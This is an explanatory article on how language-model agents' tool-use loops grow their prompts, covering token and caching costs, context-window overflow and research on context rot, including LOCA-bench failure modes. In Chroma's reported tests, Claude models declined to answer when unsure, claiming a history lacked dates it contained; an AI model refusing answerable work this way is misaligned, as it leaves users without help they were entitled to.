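# Growing context, distraction and compounding errors in the tool-use loops of language-model agents

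## How a tool-use loop works and where it can fail

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, interacting with other software along the way. The model itself only turns text into more text. To search a database or send an email, it outputs a request in a fixed format. Ordinary code then carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This cycle is called the tool-use loop. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found some version of it in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects.

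The loop is easy to build, but every step adds text that the model has to process again at each later step. Over a long run, the text grows, irrelevant parts of it can mislead the model, and early mistakes carry over into later work.

### The parts of the loop

The prompt is the text sent to a model in one call. Models process it as tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that the window has to hold the output as well as the input, so a very long prompt leaves less room for the answer.

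The harness is the program around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Its list of the harness's jobs includes building the prompt, calling external tools and keeping track of state.

A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model requests it. For each tool, the prompt contains a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a parameter schema (a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts). The text returned from running the tool is the tool result. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself and never receives the tool's code. It has only the definition and the results, so a careless description can make a good tool hard to use. The history is all the earlier messages,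 reasoning, tool calls and tool results that the harness sends again.

### One task, call by call

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to find the unpaid invoice, look up the customer and send a reminder. The harness gives the agent three tools, `find_invoices`, `get_customer` and `send_email`. The prompt then grows as follows.

| Model call | What the prompt contains | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
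| First | Standing instructions, the three tool definitions, the user's request | A call to `find_invoices` for unpaid invoices |
| Second | All of the above, the first tool call, and its result: invoice 2041, €1,200, customer C-88 | A call to `get_customer` for C-88 |
| Third | All of the above, the second tool call, and its result: the customer's name and email address | A call to `send_email` with the address and the text of the reminder |
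| Fourth | All of the above, the third tool call, and a confirmation from the mail system | A short message telling the user that the reminder has gone out |

The harness runs this loop with a few lines of code. Each model response includes a label giving the reason the model stopped. If the label is "tool use", the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. Any other label ends the loop. The model may have finished its answer, but Anthropic's page also lists a refusal and an exhausted token limit as reasons for stopping, so a harness that treats every exit as success will report unfinished work as done.

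A turn is one full cycle of model output and tool execution, so the invoice task takes three turns and a closing call. Anthropic uses the word this way in its agent toolkit documentation, but Bolin uses it for the whole run from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Figures "per turn" from different sources may therefore measure different things.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. It can use the customer number C-88 in the second call only because the harness copied the first tool result into the prompt. Anthropic calls its API stateless because the developer always sends the full history. OpenAI's API can instead accept a reference to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers forbid OpenAI to store their data. Even when the provider stores the history, the model still has to process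 it.

Real prompts start out longer than the one in the table. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of its file permissions, working folder and command shell, along with any standing instructions from the developer or user. Each new prompt then begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds to it. This allows prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning. Caching lowers the cost but does not shorten the prompt.

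Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers. The provider runs its own loop there, and a single request from the harness may trigger several searches before a response comes back. The harness gets a record of the searches afterwards, so it has less chance to trim one result before the model runs the next search.

### Where the pattern came from

Accounts of the loop usually trace it to ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described an agent that receives an observation *o* at each step and responds with an action *a*. It bases the action at step *t* on the context

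*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

which is simply everything observed and done so far. Their own contribution was to let the model also write "thoughts", passages of reasoning that change nothing in the outside world but join the context and so inform later steps.

ReAct's gains on questions of fact were modest. Using Google's PaLM-540B model and a simple Wikipedia search tool, it answered 27.4% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The same agent without thoughts scored 25.7%, and a model that reasoned without searching scored 29.4%. On a test of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for the agent without thoughts and 56.3% for the model without search. Its gains were larger in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples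 by 34 and 10 percentage points.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these results. In its tests, success depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than on interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected performance. The paper challenges the claimed benefit of the thoughts but not the use of a growing record of actions and observations, which is still standard. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a ReAct-style harness as writing its whole append-only history into the next prompt.

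### The Model Context Protocol

The loop works the same way however the harness connects to its tools, but a common standard for connecting to them now exists, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*) and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol project blog). The current specification, dated 2026-07-28, is the fifth release (Anthropic, 2026, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*). The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026 targets 30 March 2027 for the next.

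In MCP, the application that uses the model is the host, and a server is a program that offers tools to it. For the invoice task, the accounting system and the mail system might each have a server. The host gets each server's tool definitions with a `tools/list` request. When the model outputs a tool call, the host sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request and adds the result to the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes an application that merges the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model, though it also mentions loading them progressively. The protocol covers only this exchange and does not dictate how an application manages the text it receives, so the harness determines what enters the prompt and how long it stays there.

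According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the July release removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now carries everything a server needs to process it. A server that has to keep track of something between calls can issue a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument later. The maintainers found that this works better than state hidden in the connection, since the model can carry the handle from one tool to another. But the handle is text in the prompt, so a harness that deletes an old tool result may delete a handle that a later call needs.

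The same release gives tool lists a fixed order. Bolin reports that Codex's early support for MCP listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which changed the beginning of the prompt and caused cache misses.

### Growth, distraction and errors that spread

Context growth is the lengthening of the prompt from turn to turn. It is harmless in the table above, because each tool returns only a line or two. But suppose `find_invoices` returns all 400 of the year's invoices in full. The agent needs only one, but all 400 appear in the second, third and fourth prompts, even though the agent only has to write the email in the third turn and tell the user it was sent in the fourth. Without caching, total processing grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Xu and colleagues point out that once the history no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to cut, hide or summarize some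 of it.

Distraction occurs when text or a tool that the task does not need misleads the model, and it can happen even in a short prompt. Suppose the search returns two records, the unpaid invoice and a paid one from a customer with nearly the same name. If the model copies the second customer's number into its next call, the reminder goes to a customer who owes nothing, even though the context window has plenty of room left.

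Tool definitions can steer a model in the same way. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 records named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. They then offered five models a choice between two email tools that were identical except for the name of one field and a random suffix used to tell them apart. When the recipient field was named `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other, the models picked the second in only 1–10% of trials. With `receiver` in place of `recipient_id`, the share was 35–51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier rather than an email address. Either tool could have sent the message, so none of these choices was an error. The researchers had also switched off or minimized the models'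 step-by-step reasoning. Still, an agent connected to several servers may well have near-duplicate tools that are not equally suitable, and a detail as small as a field name could affect which one it picks.

An error spreads when a mistake at one step stays in the history and damages later steps. The mistake may supply false data or act as a bad example that the model follows. For example, the model might write C-83 where the invoice has C-88. The customer system then returns a valid record for the wrong firm, and the model writes that firm a polite, well-formed reminder and tells the user that the job is done. Only one step was wrong, but no tool returned an error message, and the last two steps look correct when checked one at a time.

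Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of 50 ReAct runs that had ended in wrong answers on HotpotQA. Reasoning errors accounted for 47%, including runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23%, searches returned nothing useful and the model then struggled to recover. These figures are for a 2022 model, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail, but both patterns are still worth looking for in a log.

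Each of the three failures can make the others worse. A longer prompt has more room for distractors, and when it is nearly full, the harness may drop the customer number while summarizing, so that the model fills in a wrong one. A distractor can cause the first error, and it can also lengthen the prompt by leading to a needless tool call whose result stays in the history. Errors lengthen the prompt too, because a failed call's arguments, error message and retries all stay there. Wei notes that the basic loop sets no limit on retries, so they can continue for a long time. Even if the model notices that it looked up the wrong firm, that firm's record remains in the prompt as a new distractor, with a plausible email address in it.

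Researchers disagree about how much growing context, distraction and compounding errors each contribute to failures. Xu and colleagues treat growth toward the limit of the context window as the bottleneck in long tasks. Wei puts more blame on the loop's lack of structure, since nothing outside the prompt enforces the order of dependent steps or stops a failing step, but this is a position paper without experiments. The final output often doesn't show which problem caused a failure. A reminder sent to the wrong firm looks the same whether a summary left out the customer number, the model confused two similar names, or the model miscopied a digit two turns earlier.

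## Counting the tokens a run consumes

Because the harness sends the whole history with every call, the model reads most of a run's text many times. A short formula gives the total number of tokens consumed, and a builder can compare it with the log of a real run to see which part of the prompt uses the most tokens.

### The growth formula

Let *F* be the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions and tool definitions), and let *g* be the average number of tokens that each turn adds, including reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Counting every model call as a turn, the prompt at turn *t* has

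*F* + (*t* − 1)*g*

tokens. Adding this up over *T* turns gives the total input:

*TF* + *gT*(*T* − 1)/2.

The prompt therefore grows linearly, but the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

With a fixed part of *F* = 20,000 tokens, an average addition of *g* = 3,000 tokens per turn and *T* = 50 turns, the last prompt has 167,000 tokens. Over the whole run, the model reads 4,675,000 tokens, or 28 times as many. The fixed part accounts for 1,000,000 of these and the growing history for the rest. Halving the fixed part would save 500,000 tokens, while halving the average addition would save more than 1.8 million. Doubling the run to 100 turns would increase the total to 16,850,000 tokens, 3.6 times as many.

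A tool result also adds more tokens to the total the earlier it arrives. An extra 20,000-token result at turn 5 would be included in 45 later calls, adding 900,000 tokens. The same result at turn 45 would add only 100,000.

To audit a real run, a builder needs the length of the prompt at each call. Providers report token counts with each response, but the field names can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, its API divides input tokens into those read from the cache, those written to the cache, and all others. The `input_tokens` field counts only the last group, so logging that field alone can greatly understate the prompt's length, which is the sum of all three counts. At the first call, this sum is *F* plus the user's request. Subtracting the first call's sum from the last call's and dividing by *T* − 1 gives *g*. The differences between neighbouring calls show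 which turns added the most tokens.

### What fills the prompt

Tool definitions vary widely in size. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists 325 tokens for the definition of a command-line tool on Claude Opus 5 and about 6,600 for a set of browser tools. Over 50 calls, the browser tool definitions add about 330,000 input tokens, even if the agent never opens a browser. Each MCP server can add more definitions.

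Tool results often take up far more space. In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that results made up 96.7% of the context of an agent that answers questions by searching the web by its fourth step. On HotpotQA, one of their agents used about 42,700 input tokens per question and wrote about 1,560. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. That PDF is nearly as long as the 147,000-token history in the last prompt of the 50-turn example.

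The best figures for reasoning come from SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that tests models on recent problems from public code repositories. In October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 at medium effort reasoned in about 58% of its steps, using 714 tokens on average. If that average covers only the steps with reasoning, the average over all turns is about 410 tokens. Keeping all the reasoning in the history would mean rereading roughly 500,000 tokens of it over 50 turns. Whether reasoning stays in the history depends partly on the model. According to Anthropic, its newer models keep earlier reasoning by default, while some older ones lose it when the user sends a new message. The figures for definitions, results and reasoning come from different agents, so they cannot be combined into one breakdown.

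### Token totals from real runs

The following per-problem averages come from the April 2026 SWE-rebench leaderboard, which covered 57 problems and published turn counts for only some models.

| Model | Turns | Tokens | Share read from cache | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 154 | 8.14 million | 98.5% | $1.67 | 54.4% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | about 98 | 3.75 million | 81.9% | $0.14 | 59.6% |
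| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 84 | 3.06 million | 15.7% | $0.75 | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 1.30 million | 92.9% | $1.12 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | not given | 0.77 million | 77.6% | $0.63 | 62.8% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 53,000 tokens per call. If its prompt grew steadily from a small fixed part, the last prompt would have had around 100,000 tokens, which is consistent with the leaderboard's 128,000-token limit. The model took 1.8 times as many turns as DeepSeek-V3.2 and used 2.7 times as many tokens. Token use therefore grew faster than linearly with the number of turns but slower than quadratically, as the formula predicts, although comparing two different models is only a loose test. Qwen3-Coder-Next also cost more per problem than Claude Opus 4.6, even though its price per token was about a quarter as high.

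Newer models still use a lot of tokens. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) results, dated 1 September, Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens and cost an average of $1.29 per task. The benchmark consists of 500 real software issues, and the model solved 97% of those it was tested on.

Average token counts are a poor guide to how many tokens a single run will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified problem. With the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and sometimes up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited files they had already visited.

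Bai and colleagues also asked each model to inspect the problem and predict how many tokens it would use. The predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low. A builder who needs a budget is better off measuring several runs of the same task and setting a hard limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes limits of 2 million uncached tokens, including output, and 20 million cached reads. The harness checks after every turn, and a run that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands.

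### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching makes this repeated reading cheaper, as long as the beginning of the prompt, called the prefix, stays the same. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million ordinary input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Writing a million tokens to the cache for five minutes cost $5, and reading them back cost $0.20. At these prices, the input for the 50-turn example costs:

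| Input | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads for the first time | 167,000 | $0.67 | $0.84 |
| Text the model reads again | 4,508,000 | $18.03 | $0.90 |
| Total | 4,675,000 | $18.70 | $1.74 |

Output costs extra in both cases, at $20 per million tokens, which adds $0.50 to the 50-turn run if the model writes 500 tokens per turn. The extra 20,000-token result from turn 5 would add $3.60 without caching and $0.28 with it. Caching does not remove the quadratic growth. A 100-turn run with caching would cost $4.89, 2.8 times as much as the 50-turn run.

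Some models also have a higher rate for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which happens at turn 28 in the example.

The table assumes that the cache never misses, so 96% of the input comes from it. Real agents can get close to this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that only 5–8% of their search agents' prompt tokens were new to the model. But the cached share also depends on the provider's servers. SWE-rebench attributes the low figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a shortage of memory, which probably forced its servers to discard stored prefixes and compute them again. A company that runs its own model can avoid this by keeping each run on the same inference engine so that the run's cache stays in memory, as Cognition describes in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*.

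Measured savings from caching are large but vary. When SWE-rebench turned on caching for Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025, the average cost per problem fell from $5.29 to $0.91, though a change in the set of problems may explain part of the drop. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from three providers on long agent tasks and found cost savings of 41–80%. It also found that caching the full context can increase delay, because the harness keeps writing new tool results to the cache. In its tests, caching only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, gave the most consistent benefits across cost and delay. That approach does not suit every agent. In the 50-turn example, most of the reading is history, so caching only the fixed part would still leave a bill of $15.00.

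### Edits that break the cache

Prefix matching is exact, so changing one word makes the provider reprocess everything after it. Anthropic's API puts tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes how Anthropic's coding agent works within the exact-match rule, mainly by placing stable text first and adding new text at the end.

| Change during a run | What the provider has to process again |
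|---|---|
| New text at the end of the history | Only the new text |
| A changed tool definition near the start | The whole prompt |
| Web search switched on or off | The system prompt and all messages |
| An old image or tool result removed | Everything from that point on |
| A summary in place of the old messages | The summary and what follows it |
| A switch to another model | The whole prompt |

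A single cache break is affordable. If a tool definition changes at turn 30 of the example, that call's input costs $0.54 instead of $0.04. Repeated breaks can make a run more expensive than it would be without caching. If the instructions began with a clock time and the only cache marker were at the end of the prompt, every call would write the whole prompt to the cache and never read it back, and the run would cost $23.38.

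Some cache breaks happen without anyone editing the prompt. An MCP server may disconnect, which removes its tool definitions from the prompt. On supported models, Claude Code avoids this by default by keeping those definitions out of the prefix and adding them later when needed. Anthropic's five-minute cache can also expire during a slow test suite, because the time is counted from the start of the last request that used the cache. A one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens written, which adds about $0.50 to the example, roughly the cost of one expiry at turn 30.

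Caching can make it more expensive to delete old text than to keep it. Suppose the harness removes the 20,000-token result from turn 5 when it builds the prompt for turn 30. This saves $0.08 in cache reads over the rest of the run, but the provider must reprocess at least 69,000 tokens that come after the result, at an extra cost of $0.33. Without caching, the same deletion would save $1.68. Deleting the result from a cached prompt may still be worthwhile if it is misleading the model or the window is nearly full, but trimming it before it first enters the prompt avoids the extra cost.

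### When the window overflows

If a window holds *W* tokens and the harness reserves *R* for the answer, the last turn that fits is 1 + (*W* − *R* − *F*)/*g*, rounded down. In the example, the prompt alone fills a 128,000-token window at turn 37, leaving no room for an answer. A one-million-token window lasts until turn 327. Apple's *exceededContextWindowSize(_:)* page describes a window of 4,096 tokens, a fifth of the example's fixed part. A program that exceeds it gets an error and has to start a new session.

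Other systems handle overflow differently. OpenAI's API rejects an over-long request with an error by default, according to the OpenAI reference quoted in the developer-forum thread *Conversations API*. The `auto` setting instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Anthropic's documentation recommends compaction for long agent runs. Anthropic's chat app automatically summarizes earlier messages for paying users who have code execution enabled, according to *Understanding Claude error messages*.

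An overflow error can be confusing when the visible conversation is short. In the forum thread *Responses API*, a developer kept getting one with a system prompt of only 7,000 characters and brief user messages. The developer suspected file-search results or earlier history, both of which OpenAI's servers were adding to the prompt. The overflow error message in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building harnesses, lists what counts toward the limit, including the tool definitions.

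Automatic dropping avoids the error but changes the beginning of the prompt, so each call at the limit misses the cache and costs the full price, as a participant points out in the thread *How to replicate last_messages truncation from Assistants in Responses API?* Dropping may also start early. One user reports in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* that it cut prompts to about 72,000 tokens whenever they passed 75,000, well below the models' limits.

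The oldest items may also be the ones the agent needs most. In the invoice task, they include the user's request and the result that identified customer C-88. If the API drops them, the run continues without an error message. A harness can detect this by recording the prompt length at every call, because the length should never fall in an append-only history.

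## Testing whether length alone does harm

A long prompt costs money and may overflow the context window. It can also make a model's answers worse well before the window is full, an effect called context rot. To test for it, a builder keeps the task and the necessary facts the same, changes only the amount of other text, and plots accuracy against prompt length.

For the invoice agent, the test could start from the third call of a successful run, when the model has everything it needs to write the reminder. The builder inserts 10,000, 30,000 and then 100,000 tokens of old tool results from unrelated jobs, runs each version at least 50 times, and counts how often the model calls the email tool with the right address and amount.

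However, adding text to make a prompt longer also moves the needed facts to a different place, and the content of the added text may mislead or confuse the model. Much of the disagreement about context rot comes from these two effects.

### Position in the prompt

In 2023, researchers found that models answering questions about a set of documents attended less to information in the middle of the prompt than at either end, a weakness that became known as "lost in the middle". Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked whether newer models have a similar weakness in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). They gave nine models grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test, in prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with the problem either in the middle or at the end.

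With the problem at the end, accuracy stayed between 86% and 100% at every length. Moving it to the middle of 64,000 tokens of other worked problems cut MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 96% to 8%. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 changed by no more than 4 points. But all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length, when the surrounding problems had no answers. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

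At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored the accuracy of two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. In a tool-use loop, the user's request stays near the start, and an early result such as the customer number drifts toward the middle as the history grows. Repeating both at the end is easy to try and leaves the cached prefix intact.

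### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) did much to popularize the term. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects a few relevant passages for a prompt, so it stands to gain from evidence that long prompts work badly. However, it published the code for its tests.

In the first group of tests, Chroma hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asked models a question about it. It tested each combination of needle and haystack at eight haystack lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in wording or meaning. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the work on "lost in the middle". Oddly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when the text was coherent.

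A second test more closely resembled an agent's situation. Models answered 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. In one version they received the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and in the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. Letting them reason first improved results on both versions, but a gap remained. It was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did.

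Chroma also asked models to copy a list that repeated one word except for a single variant, such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Accuracy fell as the list grew from 25 words to 10,000, and some models began to produce unrelated text. Because a longer list also gives the model more words to copy, this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of more work.

Later models show similar losses on questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and nearly all were less accurate at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points of accuracy, and the rate at which it made up answers about things not in the documents rose from 42% to 54%.

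Most of these tests required the model to find the relevant text before using it, so they don't show whether a long prompt still harms performance once the model has found what it needs.

### Length with the evidence already found

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find evidence from its ability to use it. They put the evidence for each problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. They used four kinds of problem: adding up three of 50 listed variables, GSM8K maths problems, MMLU multiple-choice questions, and short programming tasks from HumanEval.

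When asked in a separate prompt to recite the evidence and question, Llama-3.1-8B did so word for word for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Yet its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it.

The main reported result is a fall of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but only two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were tested with essays. The 85-point fall is in Llama's score on the variable sums, which dropped from 96% to 11%. Its recitation score on those sums also fell, by 17 points, so failure to find the evidence may explain part of the loss. Recitation also had its own prompt, so even a perfect score shows only that the model could find the evidence when told to recite it, and it may not have done so while solving the problem.

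Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with whitespace, and in another version moved the evidence next to the question so that the distance between them stayed the same. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it but still treated the question as coming thousands of tokens after the evidence. The table shows Llama's loss in percentage points at 30,000 tokens.

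| Filler | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Whitespace before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Larger models did better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right, and most of the other scores for the three commercial models fell by less than 10 points. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose MMLU score dropped from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model may have had trouble answering in the required format.

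The proposed remedy uses two calls. In the first, the model recites the relevant evidence, and in the second, it answers from a fresh, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents. The invoice agent could use an extra call to do the same, copying out the customer's name, address and amount owed before writing the email. The remedy depends on good retrieval, because anything the model fails to copy is missing from the second prompt.

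### Doubts about the filler

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, November 2026) challenged the masking experiment. Liu had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, find a sentence giving a secret four-digit code and report the code. When the sentence was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, the model was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50%. Since the filler was harmless when visible, the damage must have come from the masking. Liu attributes it to the long gap that masking leaves in the numbering of positions, because models never encounter such gaps in training.

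Whitespace may be no better as a neutral filler. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. *VeriWorld* (2026) found that the choice of filler can matter even in a short prompt. On a task about arranging objects in a 3D scene, adding 750 words of ordinary prose left Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a perfect score, but 750 words of repetitive filler cut its success rate to 35%. Neither filler had much effect on two other models.

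These results weaken all three controls that Du and colleagues used, but not the essay result, because essays are ordinary, visible text. Liu's main experiment also used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer on a pure retrieval task, and it has no comparison with visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The best filler for a builder's own test is probably the kind of text the agent accumulates in use, such as tool results from other jobs, with a check that none of it could pass for an answer. Filler that contradicts or resembles the needed facts does far more damage and needs a separate test.

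Task difficulty also seems to matter. The maths problems that Zhang and colleagues placed at the end of 64,000 tokens were easy for current models, and accuracy barely changed. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before harder problems. All five models they tested lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points on olympiad maths. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%. When they sorted some of the maths problems by difficulty and ran two models 50 times on each, most of the loss was on the medium and hard problems.

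### Why a longer prompt might hurt

One explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it produces the next one. Each earlier token gets a score, and the model converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the share left for the evidence is

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)).

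Every added token makes the softmax denominator larger. Suppose the evidence is one token that scores 10 and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the evidence gets 96% of the attention, and with 30,000 it gets 42%. Adding three tokens that score 9 to the first case cuts the evidence's share to 47%. A few tokens with scores close to the evidence's can therefore reduce its share about as much as tens of thousands of unrelated tokens. Real models compute many such sets of shares in parallel, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

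Liu measured the share in five small models over 126,473 trials. It accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how far the models' performance fell below their performance with a short prompt, while the logarithm of prompt length accounted for 2–8%. In one model, performance held up until the share fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. This is a correlation, since Liu did not alter the attention directly. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) comes closer to an intervention. It reports that attention to the needed text collapses as the context grows, and that a method of adjusting the model during use restores some of that attention and improves accuracy.

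Position may do separate harm, because a model has to tell apart positions it rarely or never saw in training. According to the theory in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), two positions far apart can affect the attention scores in nearly the same way, which makes irrelevant text hard to distinguish from the evidence. This would fit the harm that remains under masking, where no extra text competes for attention and only the positions change.

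A long prompt may also make models reason less before answering. With the Shakespeare passage in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b produced 66% fewer reasoning tokens on the science questions. Rodionov and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual but then spent much less time checking it. To test whether the filler itself was responsible, they took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. Starting from identical reasoning, the model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no filler in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler.

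This last effect is the easiest to look for in an agent's log. If the model reasons less per step as a run goes on, it may be checking its work less, or the later steps may just be easier. Telling the model to ignore the irrelevant text is unlikely to be enough, since Rodionov and colleagues found that prompting had only a limited effect.

### LOCA-bench, a test with tools

In all of the experiments so far, the model receives its text in advance. An agent collects its own text by deciding what to look up. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), released in February, tests agents in this situation. It has 15 basic tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails, or finding all the products in a web shop that meet certain criteria. The agent uses imitations of real services, including a calendar, a mail system and several databases, and a script checks the final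 state of the files and databases.

The instructions for each task stay the same while the environment grows. Zeng and colleagues measure the environment's size by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. They test seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random variants of each task at each size, for a total of 75 runs per size. The harness is a plain ReAct loop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

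| Environment size | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, medium effort | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 |

With 75 runs, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 11 points either way, so the small differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance. The overall decline is far too large for chance to explain.

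Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and describe four ways in which agents failed more often as the context grew.

- **Weaker reasoning across sources.** In the timetable task, an agent used the exam dates on the course website but ignored those in the emails. It also never looked up which course each exam belonged to.
- **Missed instructions.** An agent had to record its results in the format of an existing file without changing the column names. It never opened the file and made up its own column names.
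- **Too little exploration.** An agent looking for certain products fetched the first page of 100, found no matches and stopped, as if it had seen the whole catalogue. The shop had more than 200 products.
- **Altered facts.** An agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

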